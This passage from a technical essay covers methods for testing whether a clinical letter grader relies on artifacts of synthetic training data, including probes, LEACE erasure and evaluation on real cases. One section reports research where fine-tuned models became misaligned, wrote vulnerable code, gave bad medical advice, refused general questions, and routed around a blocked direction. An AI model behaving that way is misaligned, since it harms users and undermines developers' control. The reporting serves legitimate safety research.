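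5. Repeat it again with random labels.

Balancing is necessary because a probe can otherwise succeed by detecting the grade instead of the phrase. In the invented synthetic set, the stock phrase appears in 400 of the 500 urgent letters and 100 of the 500 routine ones, so a probe that detects only urgency would be 80% accurate at predicting whether the phrase is present. The developer can avoid this by keeping 100 letters of each kind: urgent with the phrase, urgent without it, routine with it and routine without it.

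If the discriminator provides no named features, the developer can train the probe to predict the discriminator's score instead. But the probe will then mostly learn whichever artifact dominates that score. In the invented case, the numbered layout dominates, so a probe could predict the score very well from activations that don't encode the phrase at all.

The random labels show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this comparison, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, still presents it as the baseline:

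selectivity = accuracy on the real feature − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang studied features of single words, such as parts of speech. In their control tasks, they gave words random labels, which a probe could learn only by memorising them. Letters need a different design because each one is unique. If every letter had its own random label, any probe would score about 50% on new letters, and the control would be too easy to beat.

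*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning and uses two controls that a hospital could adapt. The first control gave all activations from the same position the same random label, so a probe could predict the label only from the position. The second shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position. The hospital could run the same controls with clinical topics instead of positions. A probe that outperforms both controls is using information beyond the topic.

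Linear probes are usually the safer choice. Hewitt and Liang found them more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when the feature was part of speech. But selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A high control score may come from information in the activations, such as which word the model was reading, and not just from the probe.

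The training letters also need to be varied, and how varied depends on the feature. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on LLM-written conversations. A median of 7 to 11 examples of any one kind of conversation gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. A probe trained on one kind had an AUC of 0.98 on the others when the feature was a high-stakes situation, but 0.80 when it was whether a reply followed the user's instruction. For the second feature, the probe needed examples of nearly every kind. The hospital could train a probe on letters to cardiologists and test it on letters to dermatologists. If accuracy drops, adding letters to more specialties will help more than adding letters to cardiologists.

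### Encoded but not used

The main objection to relying on probes is that models often encode features they have no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They selected the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense from a collection of about 393,000 training pairs. A model trained on these pairs could not use tense to choose its answers, because tense never varied. They trained comparison models on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection.

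Probes predicted tense about equally well from both models. For one LSTM design, accuracy was 82.8% for the model trained only on the past tense and 82.9% for the comparison model (guessing would give 50%). Results were similar when probes predicted whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The developer should therefore also probe the language model before fine-tuning. If the probe does as well before fine-tuning as after, the synthetic letters didn't teach the grader to encode the artifact.

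Even at 63%, the models had encoded information that was useless for their task. Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in a smaller experiment with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The task was to say whether two strings started with the same letter, and a *c* was inserted at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the answer. Models with fewer internal units did the task just as well but encoded less about the *c*. A modern LLM has far more capacity than these models, so it may well encode many features it doesn't use.

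The numbered layout is like tense in the first experiment, since 98% of the synthetic letters have it. A probe would probably find it in the grader's activations whether or not it affected the grades. A negative result is more informative, because if good probes of several types can't find an artifact at any layer, the grader is unlikely to be using it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed features from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, and measured how often it predicted the correct word from its final layer. They removed each feature with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

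BERT was 94.0 to 94.1% accurate before any removal. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the results of removing an equal number of random directions.

| Feature | Most common label | Probe accuracy | BERT after removing the feature | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
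| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six features, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085. Six features are too few for that correlation to mean much, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that a model doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can detect.

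These results don't prove that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may process them in an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries therefore depends on the layer and on what the model is doing.

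In the row for grammatical relations, iterative projection removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. So much information was lost that we can learn little about grammatical relations in particular from the drop to 7.1%.

### Erasing a feature with LEACE

*Erasure* means altering a model's activations so that a chosen feature can no longer be read from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this against linear probes with the smallest possible change. Their formula replaces each activation x with:

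r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from x.

For a feature that is either present or absent, such as the stock phrase, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the average activation for letters with the phrase minus the average for letters without it, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, assuming that it can be inverted. Then:

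r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

The fraction is a single number that measures how much the activation resembles those of letters with the phrase. Its average is exactly 1 higher for letters with the phrase than for letters without it, so subtracting δ times this number from each activation makes the average activation the same for both groups.

If both groups of letters have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over a group is its output at the group's average activation, so both groups now have the same average output. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that developers normally use in training, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that average output. The predictor could therefore do at least as well by giving every letter that same output. Belrose and colleagues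 also prove the converse, that if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the averages are equal.

Nonlinear traces can survive. Imagine a single activation that is 0 for every letter without the phrase, and −1 or +1 equally often for letters with it. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing. But a rule that asks whether the activation is far from 0 detects the phrase every time. (Even a simple cut-off at 0.5 would be right for 75% of a balanced set, because the guarantee covers convex losses and not accuracy.)

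This happens in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new images, linear classifiers could then detect the erased attribute only slightly better than chance, with average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, but small neural networks still reached 0.863 to 0.903. A grader's later layers are also nonlinear and may use traces of the phrase that LEACE left behind, so unchanged grades after erasure don't prove that the grader ignores the phrase.

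LEACE's main advantage is that it removes much less than iterative projection. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test of coarse parts of speech on BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still didn't erase the feature completely. The choice of method also changed the conclusion, since iterative projection had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

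Because LEACE does so little damage, a developer can apply it at every layer. The developer erases the feature at one layer, runs the altered activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. This prevents later layers from using linear information about the feature that an earlier erasure missed. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech in LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

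### Reading the result as reliance

Erasure moves letters with the phrase and letters without it to a point in between, rather than turning the first kind into the second. Suppose half of the letters used to fit the eraser contain the phrase, the phrase raises the probability of "urgent" by 0.25, and the effect is proportional to the distance along δ. Erasure then lowers the probability by 0.125 for letters with the phrase and raises it by 0.125 for letters without it. These changes average to zero over a balanced set, which could be mistaken for no reliance. The developer should compute the two changes separately and take the difference between them, which is 0.25.

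This test requires the same grader before and after erasure. In a test of gender bias, Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies, and measured the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions. Erasing gender from the activations reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it back to 0.158. A developer who retrains the grader after erasure is testing a different model, which may have learned to use whatever traces of the artifact remained.

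### How erasure can remove urgency too

The most serious mistake is to fit the eraser on letters in which the artifact predicts the answer. In the invented synthetic set, this would make a grader that ignores the stock phrase appear to rely on it.

Suppose the grader stores urgency and the phrase as two separate numbers. The urgency number is 1 for urgent letters and 0 for routine ones, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. The grader marks a letter urgent when this number exceeds 0.5, and it is right 97.7% of the time. It never uses the number for the phrase, so its reliance on the phrase is zero.

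Now the developer fits LEACE to erase the phrase, using all 1,000 synthetic letters. Of the 500 letters with the phrase, 400 are urgent, so their average urgency number is 0.8. The average for letters without the phrase is 0.2. LEACE makes the two averages equal by subtracting 0.3 from the urgency number of every letter with the phrase and adding 0.3 to that of every letter without it.

| Letters | Count | Average urgency number before | After | Correct before | Correct after |
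|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with the phrase | 400 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 97.7% | 78.8% |
| Urgent, without the phrase | 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Routine, with the phrase | 100 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Routine, without the phrase | 400 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 97.7% | 78.8% |

Overall accuracy falls to 83.0%. Letters with the phrase get fewer urgent grades than before and letters without it get more, as they would if the grader had relied on the phrase. Erasing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because accuracy would stay almost unchanged.

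If the developer instead fits LEACE on the balanced set, with 100 letters of each kind, the urgency number averages 0.5 both with and without the phrase. LEACE therefore doesn't change that number, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. If every urgent letter had the phrase and no routine letter did, LEACE would erase urgency completely. There would also be no balanced subset, so the developer would have to create the missing kinds of letter by editing.

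He and colleagues explain why this conflict is unavoidable. Writing h for the activations, the covariance between the activations and the phrase has two parts:

Cov(h, phrase) = average covariance within each grade + q(1 − q) · (μ_urgent − μ_routine) · (p_urgent − p_routine)

Here q is the share of urgent letters, μ is the average activation for each grade, and p is the share of letters of each grade that contain the phrase. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the phrase is more common in urgent letters and the two grades still differ in their average activations, the last term isn't zero, so the covariance within grades has to cancel it. The phrase can then still be detected from the activations among letters of the same grade. In the table, for example, urgent letters after erasure have an urgency number near 0.7 if they contain the phrase and near 1.3 if they don't.

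They measured the damage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. A linear classifier had to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, before and after LEACE erased information about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without. Erasure lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731 and made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones.

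The remedy is to erase only the differences within each answer. The modified method makes the averages with and without a tube equal among patients with a pneumothorax, and separately among patients without one. This raised the AUC to 0.865. It didn't make the tube easier to detect within each diagnosis, where the strongest classifiers had an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.771 after ordinary LEACE. A hospital could use the method to keep all its letters instead of discarding most of them for balance, although it would still need enough letters of the rare kinds. The study was about the privacy of shared medical data, and its classifiers were trained on the erased activations. A grader under test isn't trained on them, so it may lose more accuracy.

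### Other controls

Erasing random directions is a standard control, but it is a weak one for LEACE because a present-or-absent feature occupies one direction, and deleting one random direction out of thousands will rarely affect anything. A harder test is to erase a feature that the grader encodes but shouldn't need, such as the irrelevant closing sentence used as a control for the text edits. If this changes the grades as much as erasing the phrase does, the developer has no evidence that the grader relies on the phrase in particular.

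The developer should also train a probe for the correct grade before and after erasure. If the grade becomes harder to read, the erasure has removed clinical information, and a change in the grader's output could come from that loss. (Measuring the grader's accuracy on real expert cases after erasure is a matter for the fifth view.)

Elazar and colleagues also checked what they had removed by giving BERT the true value of the erased feature as an extra input and training the final layer to use it. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so information about parts of speech was enough to make up for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other useful information. The same extra input and training also improved BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been erased, so a full recovery is slightly weaker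 evidence than it seems.

Finally, if the artifact is simple enough to edit, inserting and deleting the phrase in the text can cross-check the erasure result. If these edits change the grade by 9 points but carefully erasing the phrase from the model's internal representations changes it by 1, the grader may be using a nonlinear trace of the phrase.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes a feature

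In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many models that encoded a feature to different degrees, instead of erasing the feature. If the outcome changes with how strongly the models encode the feature, the feature probably matters.

They trained models to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays, and tested whether the models used the patient's age as a shortcut. Each model had a second output that predicted age. During training, they multiplied the learning signal from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the shared part of the model encode age more strongly, a negative factor made it do so less, and zero gave an ordinary effusion model. They trained five models for each of 25 factors, 125 in total.

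A new classifier then predicted age from each model's activations. Its average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a model trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for a guess that ignored the image. Brown and colleagues compared this error with how unequally the model performed for patients of different ages:

| Training data | Correlation between age error and inequality |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 |
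| Biased, so that patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average | −0.668 |
| Balanced by age | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means the models that encoded age less treated patients more equally. The method detected the planted shortcut and found no shortcut when age was balanced.

The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, which a probe would have scored the same, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

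A strong association in the data doesn't prove a shortcut either. In a study of a model for skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it performed very unequally across ages. Yet varying the age encoding had no statistically significant effect on that inequality (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075), though a small shortcut effect remains possible.

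For the hospital, the second output could predict whether a letter contains the stock phrase, and the outcome could be how often the grader misses urgent real letters that lack the phrase. If that rate falls as the encoding gets weaker, training on these letters produces graders that rely on the phrase. This result applies to the training data and method, but not necessarily to the grader the hospital plans to use. The balancing problem also returns, because when the phrase predicts urgency, weakening the model's encoding of the phrase may also weaken its encoding of urgency. In the original effusion data, reducing the encoding of age likewise lowered overall performance.

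### Switching off features in a sparse autoencoder

Probes, LEACE and shortcut testing all require someone to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder can suggest features nobody has thought of. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

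Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this idea in a method called SHIFT, which removes unwanted cues from a classifier. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes it, the developer finds the features that contribute to the classifier's predictions, judges whether each is relevant to the task, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. The usual test is again to predict people's professions from their biographies when gender is a misleading cue. Marks and colleagues found some features that responded to medical or academic terms and others that detected the word "he" or female names.

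If accuracy on a balanced test set improves when the gender features are set to zero, the classifier had relied on them. The hospital has a similar question about its grader. A clinician could go through the features that most affect the grader and mark any that respond to numbered headings or stock phrases. Recent methods make this search faster. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a program to select the features that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted cue. This replaces human judgment, but someone must again name the cue first. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the human judgment and reports that its method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models.

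Whether this test can separate the artifact from the target depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that this kind of test succeeds when the misleading cue has its own features, so that removing them doesn't damage the target. If a single feature responds to both polite urgency and clinical urgency, switching it off confounds the two, just as erasure fitted on unbalanced letters does. In image models, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) had to limit how many features it removed, because raising accuracy for the worst-performing group could lower it for other groups.

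People can also mislabel features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that features which seem to represent reasoning may only respond to particular words, and recommends paraphrasing the texts that activate a feature most. For example, a feature labeled "vagueness" might respond only to the word "antipsychotics". If it stops responding when the letter says "medication for psychosis" instead, which is just as vague, the label was wrong.

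### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

A developer can prevent fine-tuning from making the model depend on a feature, instead of removing the feature from the finished model. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) that prevention is often better, because the original model may need the feature for legitimate purposes. For example, formality might help a language model understand who is writing to whom.

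They fine-tune the model once and find the pattern that dominates the change in its weights. For each part of the model that fine-tuning changes, this pattern consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. They then start again from the original model and subtract from every gradient g the part that follows the pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

No one has to name the unwanted feature. The first test was on emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter model's coherent responses were misaligned, and it wrote vulnerable code, the task it was trained for, 93.9% of the time. Blocking the pattern reduced these figures to 0.0% and 92.3%. With a 2025 method that removed a labelled direction from the activations during training, they were 0.5% and 84.8%.

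Removing the direction only when the model is in use did more damage than blocking it during training. In a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice, removal during use reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions, and its score on the task it had learned fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Blocking the direction during training reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% without lowering the task score. A drop in performance after removal may therefore reflect general damage as well as reliance on the unwanted feature.

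Models can also learn to get around a blocked direction. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction found from labelled examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the training data but rose to 3.3% after two. They suggest that the model had found other directions for the same trait. A hospital that retrains its grader with the phrase's direction blocked should therefore probe for the phrase again afterwards, and check whether editing the phrase in the text changes the grades.

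The version that needs no labels is riskier for a grader. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the unwanted feature dominates the change in the weights and that the real task is complex enough to be spread over many directions. Writing code or giving financial advice is plausibly complex enough. Sorting letters into urgent and routine may not be, because much of the useful learning could lie along a single direction from routine to urgent. Blocking the dominant pattern could then keep the grader from learning the clinical distinction while it still uses the stock phrase.

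## Fifth view: judge by accuracy on real expert cases

The fifth view holds that reliance matters only if it makes the grader less accurate in practice, so the developer should look for its effects in the grader's accuracy on real expert cases. A hospital wants a grader that sorts real letters correctly. If the grader does so, it may hardly matter that its activations encode the stock phrase, or that pasting the phrase into a letter changes its answer.

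By this standard, some reliance is harmless. Suppose the stock phrase raises the share of routine letters graded urgent by 9 percentage points, as in the invented double-rewrite results. Only 2% of real letters contain the phrase, so it adds about 0.18 false alarms per 100 routine letters. But if doctors began to write their letters with an LLM and half of the letters contained the phrase, the same reliance would add 4.5 false alarms per 100, and measuring accuracy on today's letters would not have revealed this risk.

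Training a model on synthetic cases and testing it on real ones is the most decisive evidence of usefulness, according to Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*. Their survey found that most studies of clinical communication test on more synthetic text instead. Almost all of the thirteen case studies they add do the same. In one of these, a model that sorted patients' messages by clinical risk was 99.7% accurate, but GPT-4o had written both the training and test messages.

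### Four ways to look for the cost

Accuracy on real letters doesn't show what caused the errors. Four designs are meant to isolate the artifact's contribution, and each tests something different.

The simplest test compares the grader's accuracy on real letters that contain the artifact with its accuracy on those that don't. Every letter is natural because none are edited. But, like the naive estimate in the second view, the comparison can't separate the phrase's effect from the effects of other differences between the letters, such as how sick the patients are. The groups are also very unequal in size, because only about 4 of 200 real letters would contain the phrase.

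Alternatively, the developer can mask the artifact at test time by deleting the phrase from real letters and rerunning the same grader. This tests the existing model and compares each letter with itself, but it can reveal an effect only in letters that originally contained the phrase.

Both designs can miss even total reliance, such as that of the first section's grader, which has learned only the phrase. Suppose it grades 1,000 real letters, half of them urgent, and the phrase appears in 10 urgent letters and 10 routine ones. The grader calls those 20 urgent and gets 10 right, then calls the other 980 routine and gets 490 right, so its accuracy is 50% both with and without the phrase. After masking, it calls every letter routine and is still 50% accurate. Most of its errors are on urgent letters that never contained the phrase, so deleting the phrase can't affect them. Scoring the urgent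 letters separately reveals the reliance, because the grader gets all 10 with the phrase right and all 490 without it wrong.

A third design is to remove the phrase from the synthetic training letters, train a new grader on them, and test both graders on unedited real letters. This can reveal harm that masking doesn't. If the original grader is 50% accurate on real letters and the new one is 85% accurate, training with the phrase lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points.

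The fourth design keeps the phrase in the training data but randomises it across the answers. If the developer deletes it from 150 of the 400 urgent letters that have it and adds it to 150 of the 400 routine letters that lack it, choosing both sets at random, 250 letters of each grade will contain it and it will no longer predict the grade. This may work better than deletion. Because of its earlier training, a language model may treat a request for prompt attention as a sign of urgency even if the phrase never appears during fine-tuning. Training on the randomised letters teaches the model that the phrase is uninformative. Randomising the numbered layout across grades would change nothing, because 490 letters of each grade already have it. The developer would have to remove the headings from some letters of each grade.

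*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used a similar contrast to test a training method. The team added noise or a small square to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They varied how strongly the added feature correlated with the diagnosis in the training images and made it equally common in both classes in the test images.

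### What retraining can and cannot show

Retraining shows what a new model would learn from changed data, which may differ from what the existing model does. Suppose the generator also tends to open urgent letters with the patient's age. If the developer deletes the stock phrase and retrains, the new grader may learn that opening instead and do just as badly on real letters. The developer could wrongly conclude from the unchanged accuracy that the phrase was harmless, even though the existing grader depends on it entirely.

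The opposite mistake is also possible. New graders trained without the phrase may do better even though the hospital's own grader, from a different training run, never came to rely on it. Retraining is the right test for deciding how to build the next grader, but to decide whether to keep the present one, the developer has to test that grader, by editing letters or by erasing the model's internal representation of the phrase.

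Every design also needs a placebo of equal size. Deleting the phrase from 500 training letters shortens them and may leave some with abrupt endings, so the developer should train another grader after deleting an irrelevant closing sentence from 500 letters. In the randomised design, the placebo adds or removes an irrelevant sentence in the same number of letters. In masking, it deletes a sentence of similar length from the same real letters. The first design removes nothing, so its placebo is to divide the letters by an irrelevant feature about as common as the phrase. If accuracy differs as much between those groups, the difference for the phrase is weak evidence that the grader relies on it.

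### A detector that learned the generator

Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, used real images to test what happens when a generator's traces in the training data predict the answer. The images show security labels, stickers with a hologram that customers scan with a phone to check that a product is genuine. Peeling off a label exposes a grid-like pattern that marks it as void, and a neural network has to detect this pattern, which sometimes covers only a small part of the label. The task is industrial and doesn't test expert judgment, but the test set is large and consists of real scans, 26,990 of genuine labels and 2,448 of void ones.

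Wimmer and colleagues used two generators. BicycleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Palette is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. They trained a separate copy of each generator for genuine and void labels, and generated 50,000 scans with each copy. They trained the detector five times on each combination of real and synthetic scans. The table gives the detector's average results on real test scans for the GAN experiments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so the much larger number of genuine scans doesn't dominate it.

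| Genuine scans in training | Void scans in training | Accuracy on genuine scans | Accuracy on void scans | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 0.91 |
| GAN | GAN | 99% | 69% | 0.83 |
| GAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 0.56 |

Replacing the synthetic void scans with real ones made the detector much worse, even though training on real scans for both classes worked best. In the mixed training set, every real scan was void and every synthetic scan was genuine. The detector then called 88% of the genuine test scans void, and practically all of them when the images were larger and uncropped. Wimmer and colleagues think the only plausible explanation is that the detector had learned to tell real scans from synthetic ones, and the direction of the errors strongly supports this.

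Comparing the last two rows comes close to the randomised design, because a scan's source predicts its class in the mixed set but not when the GAN made both classes. In the second row, the GAN's traces could still have predicted the class to some extent, because the separate copies of the GAN left slightly different traces. This may partly explain why accuracy on void scans was 69% rather than 84%. Missing variety may be another reason, because the GAN never produced a void label with the pattern on only a small part of it.

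Nor do these results show which trace the detector used. The GAN's images contained a regular grid in their frequency spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine repeating detail an image has, but they were also blurrier than real scans. To test the frequency pattern, Wimmer and colleagues tried to remove it from the synthetic training images and trained new detectors. One method subtracted the average difference between synthetic and real spectra, and the other removed peaks from the spectrum. In the mixed condition, balanced accuracy went from 0.56 to 0.62 with the first method and 0.51 with the second. (The two class accuracies printed beside the 0.62 actually average 0.59.)

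Neither method restored performance, but both left the pattern largely in place, so they couldn't test its role. Removing peaks also changed the images' colour and brightness. When the GAN had made both classes, accuracy on void scans fell from 69% to 14% after the peaks were removed. A placebo that changed colour and brightness by the same amount would have shown how much of the fall came from those changes.

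The figures for Palette are less reliable. For the mixed training set, the paper gives a balanced accuracy of 0.76, but the class accuracies it lists, 42% and 96%, average to 0.69. After the attempts to remove the pattern, Palette's mixed-data results are identical to the GAN's, which suggests a copying error.

A hospital that trains only on letters from one generator roughly matches the second row. A hospital that adds synthetic urgent letters to real routine ones, as in the first view, is closer to the third row, and its grader could miss most urgent patients.

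### Why the overall gap is not the artifact's effect

Developers often compare a model trained on synthetic data with a reference model. Factors other than the generator's artifacts also contribute to the difference in their accuracy on real cases, so that difference doesn't isolate the artifacts' effect.

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on real texts with ones trained on texts written by GPT-3.5, across ten tasks. Training on the synthetic texts instead of the real ones lowered BERT's macro-F1 on real texts from 95.3% to 89.3% for news topics and from 97.0% to 56.0% for humour. The loss was generally larger for tasks that people judged more subjective.

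Li and colleagues found that the synthetic texts were less varied than real ones, especially for the subjective tasks. When they showed GPT-3.5 some real examples before it wrote, the score for humour rose to 86.9%. They also suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the specialist knowledge to write good financial examples. None of these explanations requires the classifier to rely on an artifact. If the generator never writes about a rare disease, the grader may fail on letters about it, and deleting phrases would not help.

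Label errors also add to the gap. *Auto-Features* (2026) trained a model on an LLM's labels for car adverts. The model scored 68.4% F1 on adverts labelled by the LLM and 55.2% on adverts labelled by people. The LLM's labels scored only 70.2% against the human ones, so the model had learned from many mistakes. The true gap is smaller, because the two sets contained different adverts and about a third of the disagreements in an audit came from errors in the human labels. In radiology, *RadAnnotate* (2026) added 30% synthetic reports to real training data, and F1 fell slightly for three of the four kinds of term the model had to find. The team thinks the most likely cause is missing labels in the synthetic reports.

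A model can also have much lower accuracy without relying more on a particular shortcut. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested image models on ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer scored 76.8% after training on real images and 51.0% after training on synthetic ones. To measure reliance on backgrounds, they placed objects on backgrounds from their own class or from another class. Switching to another class's background lowered the real-trained model's accuracy by 7.9 points and the synthetic-trained model's by 5.4, so the less accurate model seemed to rely slightly less on the background. For another network, ResNet-50, the synthetic-trained version lost more (8.5 points against 5.7).

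*When Pretty Isn't Useful* gives the best estimate of how much a generator's traces contribute. Stable Diffusion 1.5 builds an image in compressed form, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. The researchers compressed and decoded real photographs, which added the decoder's traces but kept almost all of the content. They then trained ResNet-50 on the results. Its accuracy on unaltered real photographs fell 2.5 points, from 73.0% to 70.5%, which is about a tenth of the 27.5-point loss from training on the same generator's fully synthetic images.

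This probably underestimates the total effect of artifacts, because other parts of the generator leave traces too. The drop in accuracy also depends on what else the classifier can use. When the images contained only fine detail, the decoder's traces lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 37.6%. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) used Stable Diffusion to add artifacts to real images while keeping their content similar. Every level of artifacts lowered performance, but it also attributed the weakness of fully synthetic images to differences in content.

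### Recent tests on real expert cases

Some recent studies do test on real cases that experts have judged. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, trained networks to find pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in single CT slices. Radiologists had labelled the real slices. On the first of two collections, networks trained on real slices reached an AUC of 0.872, and those trained on synthetic slices reached 0.862.

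Accuracy, by contrast, rose from 73.1% to 74.4%. The networks trained on synthetic slices missed about 44 more of the 1,000 test slices with an embolism, but they raised about 93 fewer false alarms on the 3,000 without one. This is another reason for the hospital to report accuracy on urgent letters separately.

On the second collection, the AUC fell much further, from 0.928 to 0.872. Thalhammer and colleagues had trained their generator only on scans from the first collection, which may explain the larger drop. The AUC also depended heavily on the generation method, and was only 0.777 with a simpler generator trained directly on labelled slices from the first collection.

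Studies of automated grading in education have found a similar gap. In Luo (2025), *Simulation as Reality?*, models trained on LLM-generated answers to open questions did very well on simulated answers but worse on real students' answers. Luo attributes this partly to the synthetic data lacking real-world noise and biases. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) trained a small grader without real student answers, and attributes the grader's success to more varied synthetic answers and a second round of labelling. This again suggests that differences in variety and labels cause the gap.

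Developers who supplement scarce real cases with synthetic data should compare it with a simpler method. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* made this comparison with photographs of simulated injuries on manikins and actors. Several kinds of synthetic image improved on training with the few real photographs alone, but none consistently beat AugMix, which applies ordinary automatic changes to the real photographs. Synthetic images closer to the real ones tended to help more.

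### Working with 200 cases

Expert cases are expensive, so the hospital might have only 200 real letters with a clinician's grade. Suppose the grader gets 170 right. After an ablation, it gets 14 of those wrong and 4 of the other 30 right, so its total falls to 160 and its accuracy drops by 5 percentage points.

Because the same letters appear in both tests, only the 18 letters that changed carry information about the difference. With b letters that became wrong, c that became right and n letters in all, the standard error is:

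SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(18 − 0.5) / 200 ≈ 2.1 points

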